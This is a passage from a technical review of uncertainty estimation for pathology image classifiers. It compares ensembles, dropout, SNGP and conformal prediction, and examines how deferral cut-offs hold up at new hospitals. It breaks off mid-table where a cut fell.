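*Deep ensembles* replace the repeated runs with separately trained networks. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained five copies of the same design from different random starting points. Where the training data don't determine the answer, the copies can settle on different solutions and disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg rate this as the strongest source of uncertainty estimates, because dropout tends to produce only small variations on one solution. This requires five training runs and five predictions per tile. Wimmer and colleagues point out that an ensemble of five to ten members is a coarse sample of all the plausible models. Members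 trained on the same slides may also learn the same mistake.

*Test-time augmentation* changes the image instead of the network. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues made 50 random variants of each tile by flipping, rotating and rescaling it, shifting its colours, changing brightness and contrast, and adding noise and blur. They computed the uncertainty scores from the 50 predictions. The method needs no access to the network's weights, so it also suits the locked commercial products that hospitals usually buy, provided the product accepts altered images and returns a probability for each. The spread of the predictions measures how sensitive the network is to those particular alterations. Training usually includes the same alterations, which makes the network less sensitive to them, so a stable prediction is weak evidence that the tile is familiar.

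*Multi-head networks* resemble ensembles but need less computation. One shared network computes the image features, and several small output branches, or heads, each make a prediction from them, so a tile needs only one pass. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained all the heads at once, with a loss function that encouraged them to specialise. After training the networks to distinguish normal lymph node from breast cancer metastases, they tested whether uncertainty would reveal lymphoma, which was not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.917 with ten heads, 0.883 with dropout, 0.868 with an ensemble of ten and 0.842 with a single network.

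The intervals around those figures overlap heavily, with Linmans and colleagues reporting 0.863 to 0.965 for the heads and 0.799 to 0.929 for the ensemble. The advantage may be real, but one small test cannot establish it, and that test did not involve a change of hospital. A University of British Columbia thesis, *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection*, extends the idea to classifiers trained only on slide-level diagnoses.

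### Distance from the training data

None of these methods directly measures whether a tile resembles the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the network's last layer. An ordinary last layer computes the raw score for category k as h(x)·βₖ, where h(x) is the list of features for tile x and βₖ is a list of learned weights. Suppose a familiar tile gets raw scores of 2 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.88. A foreign tile whose features are all twice as large gets scores of 4 and 0, so the network's confidence rises to 0.98 even though the tile is further from the training data.

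Ensembles and dropout networks with this kind of layer have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that, on two-dimensional toy data, both assigned low uncertainty to points far from all the training examples.

Their alternative, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes two parts of the network. A Gaussian process replaces the last layer. It treats two tiles as similar when their features are close together:

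similarity = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

The similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The uncertainty of a new tile is then

variance(x) = 1 − kᵀVk

where k lists the tile's similarities to the training tiles and V is a matrix that the training data determine. Far from every training tile, all the entries of k approach 0 and the variance approaches 1. SNGP averages the softmax over the range of raw scores that this variance allows, which pulls the probabilities towards the middle. An exact calculation would be too slow for a large training set, so Liu and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one pass through the network.

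The Gaussian process can only measure distances between features. Ordinary training lets the earlier layers discard anything they don't need to separate the categories, so a foreign tile can end up with almost the same features as a familiar one. Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent this. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than α, with α below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between them. After B blocks,

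(1 − α)^B × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^B × ‖x − x′‖

The training procedure enforces the limit by estimating each weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, and scaling the matrix down if the norm is too high.

Spectral normalisation therefore keeps different inputs distinct but only loosely preserves the distance between them. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance could still shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. Liu and colleagues expect the preserved distances to reflect meaning more than raw pixels, but the bound applies equally to a change of stain and a change of tissue. Thresholding a score that tracked these distances accurately could therefore defer correctly classified slides just because their stain was new.

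SNGP seems to need both spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the calibration error was 0.153 for an ordinary network, 0.178 with spectral normalisation alone and 0.175 with the Gaussian process alone. With both, it fell to 0.090, close to the 0.087 of a ten-network ensemble. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the ordinary network and 38.10 for the ensemble. Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and measure distances between features, such as the distance to the nearest training tiles.

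### SNGP on biomedical images

Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, compared SNGP with an ordinary (deterministic) network and with ten-run Monte Carlo dropout. Their six main datasets comprised two each of white blood cells, amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain) and colorectal tissue stained with H&E. They trained on one blood-cell set and one amyloid set, and used the colorectal tiles only as foreign input. The score was the largest softmax probability throughout. These are the AUROCs for telling colorectal tiles from familiar images:

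| Training images | Colorectal test set | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Kather 2016 | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.971 |
| Blood cells | Kather 2018 | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Amyloid plaques | Kather 2016 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.879 |
| Amyloid plaques | Kather 2018 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |

An AUROC of 0.394 means that the ordinary blood-cell network was usually more confident about colorectal tissue than about blood cells. This is a real case of the imaginary foreign tile, and ten dropout runs barely helped. SNGP corrected the problem with little loss of accuracy or speed. Its accuracy on familiar blood cells was 98.1%, against 98.4% for the other two methods, and it took 0.213 milliseconds per image, against 0.191 for the ordinary network and 1.460 for dropout.

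The shift in these tests was extreme, however, because the organ, the stain and the task all changed at once, and every answer the network could give was wrong. The colorectal results are therefore evidence about very obvious cases of unseen diagnoses. They provide little evidence about colorectal slides from a second hospital, because Meleti and Nirschl did not report training a network on one colorectal set and using the other as the unfamiliar set.

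Two of Meleti and Nirschl's comparisons kept the task the same. For blood cells from another laboratory, the AUROC was 0.957 with the ordinary network and 0.981 with SNGP. For amyloid plaques from another dataset, it was 0.464 with the ordinary network, 0.467 with dropout and 0.448 with SNGP, all slightly worse than guessing. By their measure of image similarity, the two amyloid sets were far more alike than any other pair they tested. The low AUROC might be harmless if the classifier was still accurate on the second set, but they report accuracy only on familiar images.

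*Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022) used clinical histopathology data and also found that a distance-aware method outperformed dropout and deep ensembles. However, every method it tested was less accurate and less well calibrated on novel samples.

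## Setting the cut-off

A clinic has to set its cut-off before new slides arrive, using slides it already has. Researchers mostly follow one of four rules, each of which fixes a different quantity.

| Rule | What it fixes | Slides it needs | What it assumes about future slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | The balance between catching errors and keeping right answers | Diagnosed slides, including enough that the classifier gets wrong | Right and wrong answers keep their usual scores |
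| Fixed share accepted | Coverage, often 95% | Slides from outside the training set, with or without diagnoses | Scores keep the same distribution |
| Target error rate | The highest tolerable error rate among accepted slides | Often hundreds of diagnosed slides | They are independent draws from the same population |
| Conformal calibration | How often the answer leaves out the correct diagnosis | Diagnosed slides, at least 19 for a 5% limit | They are exchangeable with the calibration slides |

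### Three rules applied to the same slides

Return to the familiar hospital from the earlier example, where the classifier errs on 40 of 1,000 slides. Youden's index treats the uncertainty score as a diagnostic test for errors:

J(t) = share of errors deferred + share of right answers accepted − 1

The rule picks the cut-off t with the highest J. Suppose one cut-off defers 30 of 40 errors and 192 of 960 right answers, giving J = 0.75 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.55. A stricter one defers 36 errors and 384 right answers, giving J = 0.50. The rule picks the first, which leaves 10 errors among 778 accepted slides (1.3%), although the second would leave 4 among 580 (0.7%).

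Deferring one more error raises J by 1/40, while deferring one more right answer lowers it by 1/960, so the rule allows up to 24 right answers to be deferred to catch one error. This ratio depends only on the classifier's accuracy, not on the harm a missed cancer does, and it would drop to 11.5 if the classifier made 80 errors.

Accepting a fixed share of slides is simpler. For a share of 95%, the laboratory sorts the 1,000 uncertainty scores from lowest to highest and puts the cut-off just above the 950th. The slides should come from outside the training set, because a network tends to be more confident about images it has already seen, which would make the cut-off too low. The rule fixes the pathologists' workload at the familiar hospital but doesn't control the error rate. If the classifier were wrong on 100 of the 1,000 slides, half of those errors would be accepted even if those 100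 slides had the highest uncertainty scores. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) therefore uses a second rule alongside the fixed share, based on how often positive and negative answers should be right. All its cut-offs come from images reserved for setting them.

A laboratory that cares mainly about errors can set a limit on them directly. It could try many cut-offs on diagnosed slides and keep the most generous one with at most 5% errors among the accepted slides, but the winner might owe its place to luck. *ShiftGuard* deals with this by using the Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate given the number of accepted cases, m, and the errors among them. When there are no errors, the bound at 95% confidence is

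U = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

A laboratory that fixed one cut-off in advance would need 59 accepted slides without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%, and 299 to certify 1%. If it compared 21 cut-offs, it would have to divide the 5% chance it allows for false certification among them, which raises the requirement for the 5% error rate from 59 slides to 118. Any errors among the accepted slides raise these numbers further.

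The *ShiftGuard* experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and set a 5% limit on the error rate among accepted images. With 1,000 labelled images for calibration, the entropy cut-off accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. This is well below the limit because the bound is conservative. With 250 labelled images, no cut-off on a feature-distance score could meet the limit, and the procedure accepts nothing when that happens. The calibration and test images came from the same source, and the guarantee does not cover distribution shift.

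The bound assumes independent cases, but pathology tiles from the same slide resemble one another, so a thousand tiles from ten slides are much weaker evidence than a thousand slides.

A laboratory may also want a stricter limit on missed metastases than on false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a procedure that allows a separate limit for each kind of error, using two cut-offs on one score. The classifier answers only when the score is below the lower cut-off or above the upper one.

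Which cases a limit covers also matters. *SCOUT* (2026), a system that locates tissue on whole-slide images, flags slides for review when it may have failed. Its limit applies to the share of all slide groups that contain an unflagged failure. With the limit at 10%, this share was 9.7% in testing (11 of 113 groups), but the failure rate among groups with no flag was 10.4%. Lowering the limit to 5% reduced the failure rate among groups with no flag to 2.9%, but the system then flagged 71% of the slides.

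All these cut-offs depend on a score meaning the same thing at the new hospital, and good ranking there doesn't establish that. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) fixed a triage cut-off on one collection of breast slides and applied it unchanged to slides from a second hospital. Its specificity, the share of negative slides it correctly cleared, fell from 48–53% to 0–7%, depending on which of four networks supplied the image features. The classifier's AUROC for the three main categories, which measures ranking, fell only slightly, from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86. Benign slides at the second hospital scored closer to lesions, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to differences in how the images were acquired. This cut-off was on the predicted diagnosis, but an uncertainty cut-off can fail in the same way.

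### Two cut-offs for lung cancer

The best-known test of Youden's rule in histopathology had a happier outcome. Dolezal and colleagues objected that earlier studies had picked cut-offs by hand after looking at the uncertainty of the validation slides. They wanted cut-offs that came from the training data alone, and set them as follows:

1. Normalise the colours of each tile and make the 30 dropout runs, randomly switching off a tenth of the units in the last two hidden layers each time. The average output is the tile's prediction, and the spread is its uncertainty.
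2. Divide the training slides into five parts. Train on four, then find the tile cut-off with the highest Youden's index on the fifth.
3. Apply that cut-off, average the predictions and uncertainties of each slide's remaining tiles, and find the slide cut-off that maximises the index.
4. Repeat this with each of the five parts held out. Keep the lowest of the five tile cut-offs and the highest of the five slide cut-offs.
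5. Train a final network on all 941 TCGA slides, and apply it to the outside slides with cut-offs fixed beforehand.

This is called nested cross-validation, because the five-part split is made inside the training portion of a larger split. The held-out portion of the larger split provides a fair test, since its diagnoses did not influence the cut-offs. Step 4 makes the rule strict about tiles and lenient about slides. It also assumes that a cut-off found with networks trained on part of the data suits the final network, whose uncertainty may be somewhat lower.

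The results at patient level were:

| Test set | Accuracy without the cut-offs | Accuracy on accepted patients | Share accepted, across training-set sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC, 416 patients | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
| Mayo Clinic, 186 patients | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95% |

The accuracies are for the largest training set, while the accepted shares are ranges across networks trained on different numbers of slides. Dolezal and colleagues put the deferred share at about a quarter overall.

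The improvement is large, and nobody tuned the cut-offs on the test slides, but deferral may not explain all of it. The first accuracy column is for a standard network that averages every tile, and the second is for a dropout network that has already discarded its uncertain tiles. Discarding those tiles could raise accuracy even if no patient were deferred, because training tiles came only from tumour areas that pathologists had outlined, whereas the outside slides contributed all their tissue. Two pathologists reviewed 36 uncertain tiles from a region of the feature map far from the boundary between the two cancers and found mostly normal lung and supporting tissue. Separating the effect of the tile filter from that of deferral would require the dropout network's accuracy on all patients, after filtering but before deferral.

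The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic is based on between 132 and 176 accepted patients, so the true error rate could still be about 2%. The rule also seems to have deferred many easy cases there, since the network's AUROC for telling the two cancers apart was still 0.94 among the deferred patients. On CPTAC, the AUROC for deferred patients was at most 0.75 at any training size, which is closer to what one would hope for in a group set aside as doubtful.

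The cut-offs stopped helping when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data. In cross-validation, the network then performed no better on accepted slides than a standard network did on all slides. At a ratio of 1:3 the cut-offs still helped, provided there were at least 200 training slides. Dolezal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the imbalance or the shortage of slides caused the failure, because even their largest 1:10 experiment had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer. Splitting those five ways leaves about five per part, and a cut-off meant to catch errors on the rarer cancer may depend on one or two of them. Many screening tasks are at least this unbalanced, which limits where the method can be used without a larger collection of slides.

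### Tumours from other organs

Dolezal and colleagues go further and claim that uncertainty thresholding remains reliable under domain shift, meaning a change between training and test data. Their main evidence comes from running the lung classifier on tumours from other organs:

| Non-lung tumours | Slides | Right without the cut-offs | Accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 700 | 98.6% | 462 (66.0%) | 99.8% |
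| Adenocarcinoma | 2,456 | 76.3% | 1,458 (59.4%) | 95.2% |
| Other types | 4,015 | None possible | 862 (21.5%) | None possible |

Under the covariate shift in the first two rows, the classifier accepted 1,920 of 3,156 slides and was right on about 96% of them, while the standard network was right on 81% of all 3,156. Nearly all the gain came from the adenocarcinomas. For the squamous tumours, deferring 238 slides reduced the number of errors from about ten to one.

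The same rule was poor at detecting slides from organs other than the lung. It deferred 39% of them, but it would also defer about a quarter of lung slides, which gives an AUROC of about 0.57 if deferral is treated as a yes-or-no flag. This hardly counts against using the rule to prevent errors.

The third row gives the results for unseen diagnoses. Deferring 78.5% of those slides gives an AUROC of about 0.77 by the same rough calculation, and the accepted slides were split almost evenly between the two wrong labels. If the classifier accepted three-quarters of lung cancers with a 2.5% error rate, as on CPTAC, and 50 of every 1,000 incoming slides showed another type of tumour, the error rate among all accepted slides would rise to about 4%.

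The rule worked best on ambiguous slides. Dolezal and colleagues used an image generator to make tiles halfway between adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, assembled them into artificial slides and gave each slide a random label. The classifier accepted at most 0.8% of these slides, against 71–93% of the real ones. But its training data had also included such randomly labelled slides, so its uncertainty about them was to be expected. The experiment is good evidence that the score finds slides near the boundary between two known diagnoses, but it does little to predict how the score will behave on slides very different from those in the training data.

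The non-lung slides also came from TCGA, the same collection as the training slides, and the software normalised their colours. They may therefore have differed from the training slides less in source site and stain than in organ. Overall, the results are much stronger evidence that the threshold reduces errors on several kinds of unfamiliar slide than that it can be used to detect such slides.

### Conformal prediction

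Unlike Youden's rule, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about the error rate. It returns a set of diagnoses that should include the correct one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a laboratory wants the set to miss the correct diagnosis on at most 5% of slides, and it has 99 diagnosed slides that played no part in training. For each of these calibration slides it computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. The general rule, as Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give it, is to take the k-th smallest of these scores as the cut-off, where

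k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

for n calibration slides and an error limit α. Here k = 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. With fewer than 19 slides, k would be larger than n, and every set would have to contain every diagnosis.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.80, the set for a new slide contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. A slide with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 gets a single diagnosis. A slide with 0.70 and 0.30 gets both, so a pathologist has to decide.

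With two categories, this is the ordinary threshold rule, where the uncertainty score is 1 minus the largest probability and the cut-off is 0.20. Conformal calibration sets the cut-off but does not improve the score, so the rule would still accept a foreign slide that the network labels with near-certainty.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration slides and the new slide is equally likely. The new slide's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The argument works for any classifier, however accurate. It fails if a new stain makes the classifier assign lower probabilities to correct diagnoses, because new slides' scores fall in the top ranks more often. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to lung slides,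 relies on the same assumption.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have drawn, but a laboratory draws one set and keeps it. With 99 slides, theory gives a 44% chance that the true figure for that set is below 95% and a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, showed the effect with tiles of colon tissue and a target of 90%. When they calibrated on 10 tiles, 19% of the calibration sets gave less than 85%. With 200 tiles, shortfalls of that size disappeared.

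Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, arguing that researchers should not use conformal sets to choose which answers to accept. The guarantee counts any set containing both diagnoses as correct. With a 10% error limit, a two-category classifier could give 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong ones and 10% double sets. It could also give 90% double sets and 10% wrong single answers, which would satisfy the guarantee even though all its single answers were wrong.

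With two categories, conformal calibration limits the share of all slides that are both accepted and wrong. The error rate among accepted slides can be as high as that limit, α, divided by coverage, so a 5% limit at 50% coverage permits a 10% error rate. A clinic that wants to control the error rate among accepted slides should use the target-error rule, which Mehrtens and colleagues also recommend. On lymph-node tiles, they could guarantee higher accuracies with 10,000 calibration tiles than with 1,000. Past a certain point, rejecting more tiles lowered the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few accepted tiles remained.

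### Prostate biopsies in Stockholm and Stavanger

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) carried out the fullest test of the method on slides in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained a system on 6,951 prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial and calibrated it on another 837. They set separate cut-offs for benign and cancerous biopsies so that the error limit would apply to each. A single cut-off can meet its target overall while failing on one class, as Mehrtens and colleagues found with photographs of skin lesions, where results were better than the target for harmless moles but fell short of it for melanomas.

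On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, with the error limit at 0.1%, the results were:

| | Wrong | Correct single answer | Flagged for a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 14 (2%) | 780 (98%) | 0 |
| With conformal prediction | 1 (0.1%) | 618 (78%) | 175 (22%) |

The system alone had missed ten cancers and raised four false alarms. The one remaining error was a missed cancer.

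The 0.1% limit is stricter than the calibration data can guarantee. The calibration set had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, and the formula above requires at least 999 in each class for a limit of 0.1%. With these smaller numbers, it would put both diagnoses in every set. Olsson and colleagues describe a slightly different calculation, which excludes a diagnosis when the new biopsy fits it worse than every calibration biopsy of that class. Under that calculation, the provable limits are 1/472 (0.21%) for benign biopsies and 1/367 (0.27%) for cancer. The 837 biopsies also came from only 123 men, so they probably varied less than 837 independent cases would have.

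Mehrtens and colleagues cite this study as an example of using single-answer sets to raise accuracy. Their objection makes little difference on the familiar biopsies, where 1 of 619 single answers was wrong (0.16%). It matters more on another test set, 179 biopsies of rare tissue that included unusual cancers and benign growths that mimic cancer. The system alone made 44 errors on these. Conformal prediction reduced the errors to 3, or 2% of the set, by flagging 143 biopsies. But only 36 biopsies received a single answer, so those 3 errors were 8% of the single answers. The 33 correct answers were all for cancers.

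The results are still encouraging, because the uncertainty score rose for unusual slides and 80% of rare tissue was flagged, compared with 22% of ordinary tissue. But the rare slides were unusual forms of the two known categories, so the test did not cover unseen diagnoses. In principle, a conformal predictor can mark a very strange slide by returning an empty set, meaning that no diagnosis fits. With two categories, one probability is always at least 0.5, so a strict error limit practically rules out an empty set. Olsson and colleagues got none on either the ordinary or the rare biopsies.

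The guarantee failed once the scanner or laboratory changed. To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues used 449 slides digitised on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. When the model was trained only on Aperio images, its error rate on the Hamamatsu images exceeded every limit they tried, although the Aperio images of the same slides passed their test of validity. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

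Olsson and colleagues present this as a strength, because the failure is easy to notice. They compared predictions from the calibration set with those from each outside set using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, 10 for Karolinska and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital could collect that many in a day or two.

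But the comparison of whole batches caught the change. A clinic relying only on the flags for individual slides would have kept accepting answers at a higher error rate than promised. The scanner result is the most convincing of the three because the slides were identical, whereas the outside hospitals also had different patients. Benign biopsies made up 56% of the calibration set, 33% of the Karolinska slides and 71% of the Stavanger slides, which could explain some of the difference the test detected.

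### Conformal limits at other hospitals

More recent tests have shown the same failure. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tiles from three of the five CAMELYON17 hospitals and calibrated them on 1,000 tiles from the same three. The prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis at the guaranteed rate at those hospitals, but not at the other two. The guarantee also failed when they kept the familiar hospitals and changed only the proportions of tumour and normal tiles. A clinic could therefore lose the guarantee by receiving a higher proportion of cancers, even if its stain and scanner stayed the same. Separate cut-offs for each class, as in the Stockholm system, should preserve the guarantee when only the proportions change.

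*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports results for four conformal procedures on pancreatic cancer patients from another cohort. The procedures targeted 95% coverage, but the best reached 85%, even though one of the four included a correction for covariate shift. The task was to assign molecular subtypes, so the figure may not apply to slide images.

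Recalibrating on local cases can restore the target rate. Mehrtens and colleagues achieved this with 1,000 diagnosed tiles from the unfamiliar hospitals. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from an outside collection gave a rate of 94.6% on a further 1,000, which is within sampling error of the 95% target. Recalibration also led to more sets containing two or more cell types, with 6.4% on the outside images compared with none on the original data.

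For a classifier with only two diagnoses, every uncertain set means a deferral. With more categories, an uncertain set can still give a useful partial answer. When Olsson and colleagues graded prostate cancers on a five-step scale, the uncertain sets typically held two grades, which still narrows the choice for a pathologist. However, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels several experts had given the same images, and found that the sets usually included the correct class but often added unlikely ones.

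Recalibrating on a mixture of hospitals can leave the newest one unprotected. Zhou and colleagues show that if a classifier has memorised 90% of the cases in a population, it can meet a 90% coverage target by covering all of those and missing every other case. The same could happen in a laboratory that gets 90% of its slides from its own hospital and 10% from a new sender. Checking the new sender's slides separately would reveal the problem, but guaranteeing coverage for that sender would require a separate calibration set of its slides. Zhou and colleagues propose training a second, smaller model on recent diagnosed cases to predict when the original classifier will be wrong, then using its output in the calibration. This also requires diagnosed cases from the new population.

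## Testing the threshold on another hospital's slides

To test whether a cut-off works at a new hospital, researchers have to choose it using slides from other hospitals, then apply it unchanged to the new hospital's slides. Few have done this in histopathology. Most published experiments measure how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones, or unfamiliar tissue above familiar tissue, on slides from outside the training hospitals. These experiments are useful because a score that ranks poorly has no good cut-off. But they don't show how a fixed cut-off would perform, even when the score ranks well.

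### Designing the test

The test should hold out whole hospitals. If some of a hospital's slides are in the training set, the network can learn that hospital's stain and scanner, and its remaining slides are no longer unfamiliar. Splitting tiles at random is worse, because neighbouring tiles from one slide end up in both the training and test sets. Researchers should also make every choice that affects the result, including the dropout rate, the colour normalisation, when to stop training and the cut-off itself, without using the held-out hospital's slides. With five hospitals, they can train on four and test on the fifth, then rotate until each has been held out once.

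Results should be reported separately for each outside hospital. Suppose a cut-off accepts 80% of slides at the training hospitals, and 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. Two new hospitals then send 1,000 slides each. The rule accepts 500 from the first, with 10 wrong answers, and 850 from the second, with 51 wrong answers. Pooling them gives 68% coverage and a 4.5% error rate, which describes neither hospital. At the first, the accepted answers are as reliable as before, but pathologists receive two and a half times as many deferred slides as expected. At the second, the error rate has tripled, but the system would seem to be doing well because pathologists receive fewer deferred slides.

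The test also needs the model's error rate when every slide is accepted. If that rate was 6.2% at the second hospital, the threshold achieved almost nothing there, because the model would have misclassified 7.3% of the deferred slides, compared with 6% of the accepted ones.

Estimating any of these figures reliably takes more slides than most studies have. Three errors in 100 accepted slides are compatible with a true error rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, a study would need roughly 750 accepted slides from each hospital, and more if several come from the same patient. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) separates the uncertainty of a model's prediction from the uncertainty of a published result, which is how much the result would change with different test cases, a different training seed or a different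 split of the data. It describes benchmarks that use two dozen slides to compare methods trained on tens of thousands. Repeating the training with new seeds measures only part of the uncertainty in a result. A claim about new hospitals in general also depends on the number of outside hospitals tested, which is usually one or two.

Dolezal and colleagues' study of lung cut-offs and Olsson and colleagues' study of prostate biopsies come closest to this design. The lymph-node studies below mostly measure ranking, and they do so on tiles.

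### New hospitals where accuracy held up

Thagaard and colleagues developed their lymph-node classifiers on 372 slides from six hospitals, the five in CAMELYON17 and one other. They tested them on 129 slides from two of those hospitals and on 135 from a hospital that had contributed nothing to development. A further test used 81 lymph-node slides from another new hospital, where the metastases came from colon cancer instead of breast cancer. In each cell, the first figure is for a single network and the second for an ensemble of five:

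| Test tiles | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC for errors | Estimated error rate after deferring 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 90.5% / 90.1% | 4.9% / 2.1% | 0.826 / 0.839 | 4.5% / 4.4% |
| New hospital, breast cancer | 94.3% / 94.3% | 2.1% / 0.6% | 0.777 / 0.823 | 3.1% / 2.5% |
| New hospital, colon cancer | 79.0% / 78.1% | 11.8% / 7.5% | 0.767 / 0.786 | 14% / 14% |

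The last column is a rough calculation from the accuracy and AUROC, not a result from the study. It assumes that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the cut-off defers exactly 20% of each test set. A cut-off fixed in advance would not defer exactly 20% of each set.

The networks made fewer errors at the new breast-cancer hospital than at the training hospitals, so this was a mild test. Even so, the single network became noticeably worse at ranking its errors, while the ensemble lost little. Thagaard and colleagues had predicted that errors would be harder to detect on less familiar data, and this held for three of their four methods. But because there were fewer errors overall, a clinic would probably still have had fewer wrong answers among the accepted tiles at the new hospital.

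Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained on slides from only two hospitals and got a similar result. They tested on about 40,000 tiles from each country, half of them tumour. Accuracy was 91.4% on the Dutch tiles and 91.8% on the Swedish ones. The AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.798 to 0.779 for a single network, from 0.818 to 0.791 for an ensemble of five, and from 0.807 to 0.788 for test-time augmentation. The shift may have been small, since one Swedish scanner was the same make and series as one of the Dutch scanners.

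The abstract of the Swedish study describes the benefit more strongly, as "detecting between 70 and 90% of the mispredictions". That figure is probably a range of AUROCs rather than a share of errors caught, because it matches the AUROCs in the study's tables and the researchers never set a cut-off for deferral. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the ensemble's AUROC of 0.791 means that a cut-off that deferred 10% of the correct predictions would catch only about 45% of the errors.

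The top of the range also depends on using a stricter cutoff for labelling a tile as tumour. When the cutoff is a tumour probability of 0.9 instead of the usual 0.5, the ensemble's AUROC for detecting errors on Swedish tiles rises from 0.791 to 0.857, but accuracy falls to 88.9%. The extra errors are tumour tiles with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9, which are easy to catch because they already have high uncertainty on any of the usual scores. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues noticed this trade-off and suggest that uncertainty may help weaker classifiers more. AUGRC, which accounts for both the ranking and the number of errors, does not support that here. It is about 0.019 at the usual cutoff and 0.020 at the stricter one, where lower is better.

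Another of their conclusions looks doubtful. They report that their own score, calculated from the average tumour probability, was the only one of four to keep its advantage over a single network on the Swedish tiles. With two categories, that score and predictive entropy must rank tiles identically if they use the same averaged probabilities. Their AUROCs are identical on the Dutch tiles, but on the Swedish tiles they are 0.791 and 0.766 for the ensemble, so either the two calculations used different predictions or one contains a mistake. Until someone explains the difference, it is not a good reason to prefer one score to the other.

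Monte Carlo dropout is harder to judge because the two groups got very different results with the same dropout settings. Thagaard and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.798 for detecting errors at the new breast-cancer hospital, slightly better than their single network. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues got 0.622 in Sweden, far worse than their single network. The networks differed in size, but neither group's experiments explain so large a gap.

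Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also tried using uncertainty without deferring anything. They combined it with the single network's tumour probability, s, to make a new tumour score:

f = ((u / P)¹⁰ + s¹⁰)^(1/10)

Here u is the uncertainty and P is its 99th percentile. The exponent is so large that f is close to the larger of u / P and s, so the classifier tends to call a very uncertain tile tumour even when s is low. In Sweden this raised the AUROC for finding tumour only from 0.968 to 0.972 at best. Accuracy also stayed high over a wider range of classification thresholds, which is a more practical gain because it could help at a hospital where the best threshold is different.

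### When the cancer itself looks different

The colon metastases in Thagaard and colleagues' experiment were a much harder test than the new breast-cancer hospital. They are adenocarcinomas too, so the correct answer was still "tumour", but the networks were wrong on 21% of the tiles and became more overconfident. The single network's uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones almost as well as it had at the new breast-cancer hospital (AUROC 0.767 against 0.777), but there were far more errors to catch. If the estimate in the table is roughly right, one in seven accepted answers would still be wrong after a fifth of the tiles had gone to a pathologist.

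On the Swedish slides, the ranking itself failed for one type of breast cancer. About 70% of breast cancers are ductal carcinomas and about 10% are lobular ones, which spread in a pattern that pathologists also find harder to see. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues made two test sets from these slides, one with 3,480 ductal tumour tiles and the other with 3,480 lobular ones. Both sets used the same 3,480 healthy tiles. The comparison therefore changed the cancer type but not the hospital, although the lobular tiles came from just 14 slides with tumour.

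| Swedish tiles | Accuracy | AUROC for errors, single network | AUROC for errors, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
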